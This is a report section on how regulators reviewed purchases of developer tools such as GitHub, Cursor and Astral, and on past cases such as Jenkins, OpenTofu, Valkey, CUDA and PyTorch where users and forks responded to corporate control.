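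The new data comes from Copilot, which didn't exist in 2018, so it doesn't undercut the Commission's decision about the data GitHub had then. Anthropic and OpenAI collect similar data from their own agents. The Commission's reasoning about private code has held up less well. It relied partly on GitHub's terms of service, which limited what Microsoft could do with that code, and GitHub has since rewritten them. GitHub still doesn't train models on private code that it only stores, but the new terms let it train on private code that a customer gives to Copilot, unless the customer opts out. The Commission hadn't asked for a commitment, which would have been harder to change than terms of service.

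### Reviews of the recent purchases

No competition authority appears to have opened an in-depth investigation into any of the main purchases of developer tools since 2025. The largest, SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, closed quickly. The companies signed their merger agreement in June, and Quartz (2026) reported that they still needed regulatory approval. SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (2026) announced the end of that process on 13 August, and the sale closed the next day.

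| Purchase | Agreed or announced | Time until clearance or closing |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, by Microsoft | 4 June 2018 | 137 days, to EU clearance |
| Astral, by OpenAI | 19 March 2026 | About six weeks, to closing |
| Ona, by OpenAI | 11 June 2026 | 60 days, to closing |
| Cursor, by SpaceX | 16 June 2026 | 59 days, to closing |
| Pierre, by OpenAI | 4 November 2026 | Awaiting approval in early December |

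A quick review doesn't mean the authorities were careless. American law normally makes companies wait 30 days after they notify the government of a large deal, and the government can extend the wait if it wants more information. SpaceX had little business in code editors before it bought Cursor, so the deal removed no obvious competitor from that market. The harder question was whether SpaceX would favour Grok over the other models in Cursor, but the makers of those models are large companies with other ways to reach programmers.

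American merger filings are confidential, and the government doesn't normally explain why it has allowed a deal. The European Commission's 25-page GitHub decision includes market shares, customers' answers and predictions. Nobody can check the recent American reviews in the same way, because the authorities haven't published predictions about what SpaceX or OpenAI would do.

Some purchases may be too small to require a review. In 2026 American companies generally had to notify regulators only of deals worth more than $133.9 million. Promptfoo's earlier valuation was below that limit, although OpenAI may have paid more. The government can still challenge a smaller deal or one that has already closed, although this is difficult. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission sued over Facebook's 2012 purchase of Instagram, and it lost at trial in November 2025.

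EU merger rules can fail to cover free tools because they depend mainly on revenue. Under the main test, at least two of the companies must each have more than €250 million in yearly sales in the EU. GitHub fell short when Microsoft bought it in 2018. The Commission could review the purchase only because Austria, Cyprus, Germany and the United Kingdom could each have reviewed it, Microsoft asked for a single EU review instead, and none of the four countries objected. Bun had no revenue, so it would have failed the main test however many programmers relied on it.

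Germany and Austria also consider the purchase price, which helps them review expensive purchases of companies with few sales. But a 2024 Court of Justice judgment prevents the Commission from accepting a case from a country that has no power to review the deal itself. Some countries have therefore given themselves the power to review small deals. Italy used such a power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for sharing AI chips among users, to the Commission. The Commission cleared the purchase that December.

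Hiring a company's staff instead of buying the company doesn't always avoid merger review. In 2024 Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, decided that Microsoft's hiring of most staff at the AI company Inflection counted as a merger, and then cleared it. OpenAI's hiring of Context.ai's team and Anthropic's hiring of Humanloop's could raise the same issue, but both start-ups were much smaller than Inflection.

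Pierre is the one purchase in the table that regulators could still block. The reasons for clearing GitHub apply even more strongly to Pierre, which is a far smaller host and whose customers can also use Git to move their code elsewhere. Regulators could ask OpenAI for two commitments that the Commission never sought from Microsoft: to give rival agents the same access as Codex, and not to train models on customers' private code without their permission.

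## Past cases of company control over programming tools

Programmers can stop using a tool if they dislike what its new owner does, even if regulators have allowed the purchase. In some past cases most of them left within a few years, while in others the owner has kept them for more than a decade. Almost all the tools in these cases were at least partly open source, so an open licence alone doesn't explain the difference.

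### Hudson and Jenkins

Hudson was an open-source program that automatically built and tested a team's code after each change. Kohsuke Kawaguchi wrote it at Sun Microsystems, which Oracle bought in January 2010. Anyone could copy the code, but late that year Oracle claimed the name "Hudson" as its trademark. Kawaguchi wrote in *Bye bye Hudson, Hello Jenkins* (2011) that talks with Oracle about the project's future had failed.

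Bayer (2011), in *Jenkins!*, reported that eligible voters then chose, by 214 to 14, to rename the project Jenkins. More than half of all votes came from ineligible voters, but Bayer said counting them wouldn't have changed the result. An earlier post on the project's website, Jenkins (2011), described the change as a new name for the same project, not a fork, because Kawaguchi was its "key component".

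Oracle kept developing Hudson, and in May 2011 it proposed moving the project to the non-profit Eclipse Foundation. Kawaguchi complained that Oracle had earlier refused to let a neutral body hold the trademark, but an Oracle executive disputed this. An analyst quoted by ADTmag (2011) thought the volunteers had overreacted and suggested that the two projects reunite. The projects stayed separate, and the Eclipse Foundation ended Hudson in 2017.

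The trademark seems to have hurt Oracle more than it helped. Page explained in *Hudson CI Packaging and Integration* that Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, would distribute Jenkins partly because Jenkins didn't have Hudson's trademark problems.

Leaving Oracle didn't protect Jenkins from later competitors. The Django Software Foundation's *Django Developers Survey 2026* (2026) covers 3,468 users of Django, a Python tool for building websites. 8% of them used Jenkins or Hudson, while 51% used Microsoft's GitHub Actions.

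### Terraform and OpenTofu

Terraform sets up computing services from a written description. If a tennis club's programmer writes that the booking page needs two servers and a database, Terraform orders them from a cloud company and keeps a record of what it has set up.

On 10 August 2023, HashiCorp announced that future versions of its tool Terraform would no longer be open source (HashiCorp, 2023). The new licence restricted competitors' commercial use. Critics quoted by LWN, a news site about open-source software, objected that companies couldn't know what HashiCorp might later count as competition. Within weeks, a group of companies forked the last open version. They named the fork OpenTofu and placed it under the Linux Foundation, which reported pledges from more than 140 organizations and a commitment of at least 18 full-time developers for five years (Linux Foundation, 2023).

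HashiCorp also controlled the main registry of plug-ins that connect Terraform to different cloud services. TechTarget reported that HashiCorp changed the registry's terms to allow downloads only for use with Terraform. OpenTofu's developers had a replacement working before the end of the year, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenTofu Release Candidate Is Out, GA Set for Jan 10th*. By January 2025 it listed about 4,000 plug-ins (SE Radio's *Christian Mesh on OpenTofu* (2025)). They could build their own registry because the rules for connecting a plug-in were open.

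In April 2024 HashiCorp's lawyers accused OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform, of copying code from Terraform's restricted version. Runtime's *Why HashiCorp's threats to a Terraform fork fell flat* judged that the lawyers had very little evidence. OpenTofu (2024) replied through its lawyers that the two teams had written the disputed feature independently.

Estimates of how many Terraform users have moved to OpenTofu differ greatly. *Terraform, OpenTofu and Pulumi* (2026), a blog post by a Terraform user, puts OpenTofu's share at about 12% in early 2026 but doesn't identify the surveys behind that figure. In Futuriom's *Fidelity Ditches Terraform for OpenTofu* (2025), the head of Spacelift, which sells software for running both tools, said half of the deployments in Spacelift's data used OpenTofu. Spacelift's staff wrote much of OpenTofu, so its customers were unusually likely to try it. AlgeriaTech's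 *The IaC Landscape Has Never Been More Contested* cites a 2025 survey in which Terraform still had about 62% of the market, although only 47% planned to keep it long term.

### Redis and Valkey

Redis keeps data in a computer's working memory so that programs can read it quickly. The company behind it, also called Redis, wrote in 2018 that the project would always keep its permissive licence. It broke that promise in March 2024 by switching to more restrictive terms, saying that cloud companies were profiting from its work. Anthropic has made a similar promise to keep Bun under the MIT licence.

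Eight days later, programmers who had worked on Redis for Amazon, Alibaba and other companies launched a fork called Valkey. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted the people who regularly changed each project's code before and after such splits. Foster works for CHAOSS, a group that measures the health of open-source projects. The table covers people who made at least five commits.

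| Project | Period | Owner's employees | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform | Year before the new licence | 21 | 2 |
| Terraform | Year after | 24 | 2 |
| OpenTofu | First year | – | 31, at 11 organizations |
| Redis | Year before the new licence | 6 | 12 |
| Redis | Six months after | 7 | 0 |
| Valkey | First six months | – | 29, at 10 organizations |

After Redis adopted a more restrictive license in 2024, it lost all its regular outside contributors, who had made 54% of its commits in the previous year. Of the first 29 regular contributors to Valkey, a fork of Redis, 18 had worked on Redis. By the end of its first year, Valkey had 52 regular contributors, 22 of whom had worked on Redis (Foster 2026, *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*).

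Terraform had almost no outside contributors to lose. None of OpenTofu's 31 contributors had worked on Terraform before, so they had to learn the code as they went. Employees of Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr wrote 80% of the lines these contributors added. All three sell services for running Terraform, and the new licence threatened that business. *Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Afzali and Link, 2026) studied Terraform and three other projects with new licences and found no mass departure of their main outside contributors, so Redis may be unusual.

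Valkey has kept up with Redis. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey had slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months of 2025, although forks typically decline soon after they start. AWS's *Valkey turns two* puts Valkey's pace of development at roughly double that of Redis, but it counts a different kind of contribution, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, helps develop Valkey and sells it as a service.

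Users moved much more slowly than contributors. In the Django survey, more than two years after the split, 53% used Redis and 7% used Valkey. Some people may have answered "Redis" out of habit, because programs can switch to Valkey with little or no change. But the gap is large, especially since 75% of Redis users in a mid-2024 survey of 151 people had said they were considering a move. That survey appears in *Adoption Trends Through a Valkey Lens* by Percona, which sells support for Valkey. The European Commission relied on similar predictions that users would switch when it cleared Microsoft's purchase of GitHub.

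AWS says its customers have moved hundreds of thousands of groups of servers to Valkey. A cloud company can offer a replacement, set its price and do much of the work of switching, so its customers may find switching easier than a programmer who runs Redis on their own does.

Redis added an open-source licence again in May 2025, though it was stricter than the earlier one. The fork may therefore have helped even people who stayed with Redis.

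### Nvidia's CUDA

Nvidia has controlled CUDA since releasing it in 2007. CUDA lets programmers run code on Nvidia's graphics chips, which can do thousands of calculations at once. It includes a programming language closely related to C++ and libraries of ready-made routines, many of them closed-source. Nvidia supports CUDA only on its own chips, and its licence forbids people to reverse-engineer the output of CUDA's tools to run it on a rival's chips.

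Part of the work of moving CUDA code to AMD's chips is easy. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, offers a similar system called HIP and a tool that replaces CUDA's commands with HIP's. For example, the command that reserves memory changes from "cudaMalloc" to "hipMalloc".

Code that depends on how a chip works is harder to move to another company's chips. Nvidia's chips run calculations in groups of 32, while AMD's main data-centre chips use groups of 64. A program can add up 32 numbers in five steps by repeatedly adding one half of the group to the other, leaving 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1. Adding up 64 numbers this way takes six steps. If a translation tool changes only the names of the commands, the program may stop after five steps and leave half of the numbers out of its total.

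Other code gives the right answer but runs slowly. Chips multiply large tables of numbers by copying small blocks into fast memory beside the processor. Two blocks of 128 by 128 numbers, at 4 bytes each, take up 128 kilobytes:

2 × 128 × 128 × 4 = 131,072 bytes

Each processing unit on Nvidia's H100 can set aside up to 228 kilobytes for this purpose, but each one on AMD's MI300X has only 64. The programmer could use blocks of 64 by 64, which take 32 kilobytes. The chip would then use each number 64 times instead of 128 before fetching it again, so it would read twice as much from its slower main memory. A good translation may need a different method rather than just smaller blocks.

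AI has made moving CUDA code to other chips much faster. In January 2026 a programmer reported that Claude Code had moved the CUDA part of a program to AMD's system in about 30 minutes. Bun's move from Zig to Rust showed that agents can translate a large program well when it has thorough tests, but GPU code also has to be fast. An agent can time the new code on the chip and try other block sizes.

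Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would need $40 million of AMD chips to run a well-tuned program. If the translated program runs at only 80% of that speed, the company needs 25% more chips:

$40 million × (1 / 0.8 − 1) = $10 million

An agent that cuts the cost of translation from $2 million to $100,000 saves much less than the $10 million for extra chips, so an agent that makes the code faster would matter more than one that only makes it work.

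Many AI programmers never write CUDA. They use PyTorch, a library that also runs on AMD's and Google's chips, so its maintainers do most of the work of switching to another company's chips. Nvidia still dominated the market for specialized AI chips in 2023, 16 years after it released CUDA. Translating code for other chips can reduce Nvidia's software advantage, but it can't give a rival more factory capacity or replace the chips a customer has already bought.

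### VS Code and its extensions

Microsoft released the code editor VS Code in 2015 and made most of its source code available under the MIT licence. Programmers use extensions to add features, such as finding errors in C++ code or working on a remote computer. Microsoft's marketplace for extensions is not open source, and its terms allow use only with Microsoft's own products. Some popular extensions, including Microsoft's Pylance for Python, have similar restrictions.

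Cursor began as a fork of VS Code, but its makers couldn't copy Microsoft's extension marketplace. In April 2025, Microsoft's C++ extension stopped working in Cursor. Cursor's makers turned to Open VSX, a marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation, and to open-source replacements for Microsoft's extensions. Even so, a developer may stay with VS Code if the extension she uses most isn't available elsewhere.

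Microsoft kept most of its users. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), 75.9% of respondents used VS Code, 18% used Cursor and 5% used Windsurf (Visual Studio Magazine's *Stack Overflow Dev Survey* (2025)). Respondents could choose more than one editor, so many Cursor users probably hadn't left VS Code entirely. But Cursor reached 18% only about two years after its launch. Many programmers accepted the inconvenience of the closed marketplace in return for better AI features.

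### TensorFlow and PyTorch

Google released TensorFlow, an open-source library for building AI models, in November 2015. Facebook released PyTorch in early 2017, and by 2019 it was more common than TensorFlow in papers at several leading AI conferences. Researchers who preferred PyTorch could switch to it without forking TensorFlow.

In the first version of Google's TensorFlow, a programmer had to describe a whole calculation before running it. If she tried to print an intermediate result, she got a description of it instead of its value, because the program hadn't calculated it yet. PyTorch calculated each line as it ran, so she could debug her code like any other Python program. Google made TensorFlow work similarly in September 2019, but the new version required changes to much existing code. Users who had to rewrite their programs anyway had a good opportunity to try PyTorch.

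Google introduced a TensorFlow developer certificate in 2020. The exam cost $100, and candidates had five hours to build working models. Google closed the programme in 2024. Many researchers had already stopped using TensorFlow when the certificate was introduced, so we can't tell from this case whether an earlier one would have kept them. Businesses with working TensorFlow systems had more reason to stay, and the certificate was mainly useful to people who wanted jobs at those businesses.

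Most researchers switched to PyTorch while Facebook, also a large company, still controlled it, so they weren't rejecting corporate control. Facebook moved PyTorch to a foundation only in 2022.

### The cases side by side

The shares in the last column come from different kinds of evidence and aren't directly comparable.

| Tool and owner | What the owner controlled | What it tried | How users responded | What moved, and how fast |
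|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson, Oracle | The name | Claiming the trademark | Its founder and most volunteers renamed the project | Most of the community within months |
| Terraform, HashiCorp | New versions, the name and the registry | Restricting competitors | Competitors built a fork and a registry | Between about 12% and half of use in roughly two years |
| Redis, Redis | New versions and the name | Restricting cloud companies | Outside contributors built a fork | All regular outside contributors in six months; 7% of Django users in two years |
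| CUDA, Nvidia | Chips and closed libraries | Keeping CUDA on its own chips | Rivals built translators and alternatives | Nvidia still had 90% of the market after 16 years |
| VS Code, Microsoft | The marketplace and some extensions | Keeping them out of copies | Forks used another marketplace | Cursor reached 18% in about two years, but VS Code still had 76% |
| TensorFlow, Google | New versions and the certificate | Promoting it and certifying skill | Researchers chose PyTorch | Most papers at several leading conferences in under three years |

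### What a fork can copy

Developers who fork an open-source tool can copy its code, tests and file formats. Voss argues that Valkey and OpenTofu succeeded because they could also keep the original tools' connections to other software. Valkey accepts the same commands as Redis, and OpenTofu reads Terraform's records and uses the same plug-ins. Users can therefore switch to either fork without rebuilding everything around it.

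A fork doesn't come with the original tool's name, registry, marketplace or paid maintainers, and the effort needed to replace them varies widely. Jenkins' volunteers needed a vote and new web addresses. OpenTofu's developers took a few months to build a registry, which they could fill because most of the plug-ins were open source. The makers of VS Code forks can't reuse Pylance in the same way, because Microsoft hasn't published all of the extension's code.

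Maintainers are a continuing expense. If a developer costs $200,000 a year (an invented figure), OpenTofu's pledge of 18 developers for five years was worth $18 million. Few volunteers could pay that, but it may be a reasonable expense for companies whose products depend on the tool. Hardware is the most expensive asset to replace, because a rival to Nvidia has to design chips, find a factory to make them and persuade customers to buy them.

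An owner can also restrict a tool without changing its licence. Foster describes how Perforce moved the development and releases of Puppet, a server management tool, out of public view, and users then created a fork called OpenVox. Buoyant put stable releases of the network tool Linkerd behind a paywall but kept the rest of the project open. In both cases the company used its control of finished, tested releases, which many users need more than they need the source code. Anthropic similarly controls when the public gets a regular release of Bun.

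### Bun, uv and Cursor

| Tool | What outsiders can copy | What they can't copy | How users could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Code and tests | The name, Anthropic's engineers and its unreleased models | Move to Node.js or a fork |
| uv | Code and tests | The name and OpenAI's engineers | Move to another package manager or a fork |
| Cursor | Only the parts taken from VS Code | The name, the AI features, Cursor's own models and its servers | Move to VS Code or another editor |

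Anthropic and OpenAI don't control the registries that their tools use most. Bun normally fetches packages from npm, which belongs to GitHub, and uv fetches them from PyPI, which the non-profit Python Software Foundation runs. OpenAI therefore couldn't bar a fork of uv from its main registry, as HashiCorp did with OpenTofu. A fork would have to replace one smaller service, in which Astral's team prepares the ready-made copies of Python that uv can install. The method for making these copies is open source, but somebody would have to keep producing them.

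Bun and uv most resemble Terraform, because the owner's employees do most of the work on them. OpenTofu shows that outsiders can take over such a tool if enough money depends on it. The makers of rival coding agents would have a reason to pay for a fork of Bun. A fork of uv could find wider support, since 43% of the Django survey's respondents use uv.

Nobody outside SpaceX can fork Cursor, because most of what its makers added is closed source. But a competitor could start from VS Code, as Cursor's makers did. SpaceX would keep the data from Cursor's users and Cursor's contracts with large companies, while an individual programmer could move to a similar editor in a day.

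### Cases that attracted less attention

Jenkins, OpenTofu and Valkey make forks look like a dependable protection, but most disputes don't produce a successful one. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to restrictive licences between 2018 and late 2024. Only five had forks that lasted:

5 / 18 ≈ 28%

Even this overstates the number of separate successes, because the five forks came from only three companies' licence changes. MongoDB changed its database's licence in 2018, and no fork followed. Its users may have accepted the new terms, moved to another database or lacked the money to maintain a fork.

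HashiCorp and Redis restricted their licences to stop other companies from earning money with code that HashiCorp and Redis had paid for. That motive doesn't apply well to Anthropic or OpenAI, which mainly want programmers to use their models and agents. A restrictive licence could drive those programmers away. Less noticeable changes would serve Anthropic and OpenAI better and are much less likely to provoke a fork.

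Owners who cause no dispute rarely appear in accounts like these. Google has led development of the programming language Go since 2009, and Microsoft has led TypeScript since 2012, and neither language has had a fork that attracted many users. The companies may have behaved well because they wanted to, or because they knew that users could leave. A fairer study would start with every widely used tool that changed owners in a given year and follow each for the same length of time, whether or not anyone complained about it.
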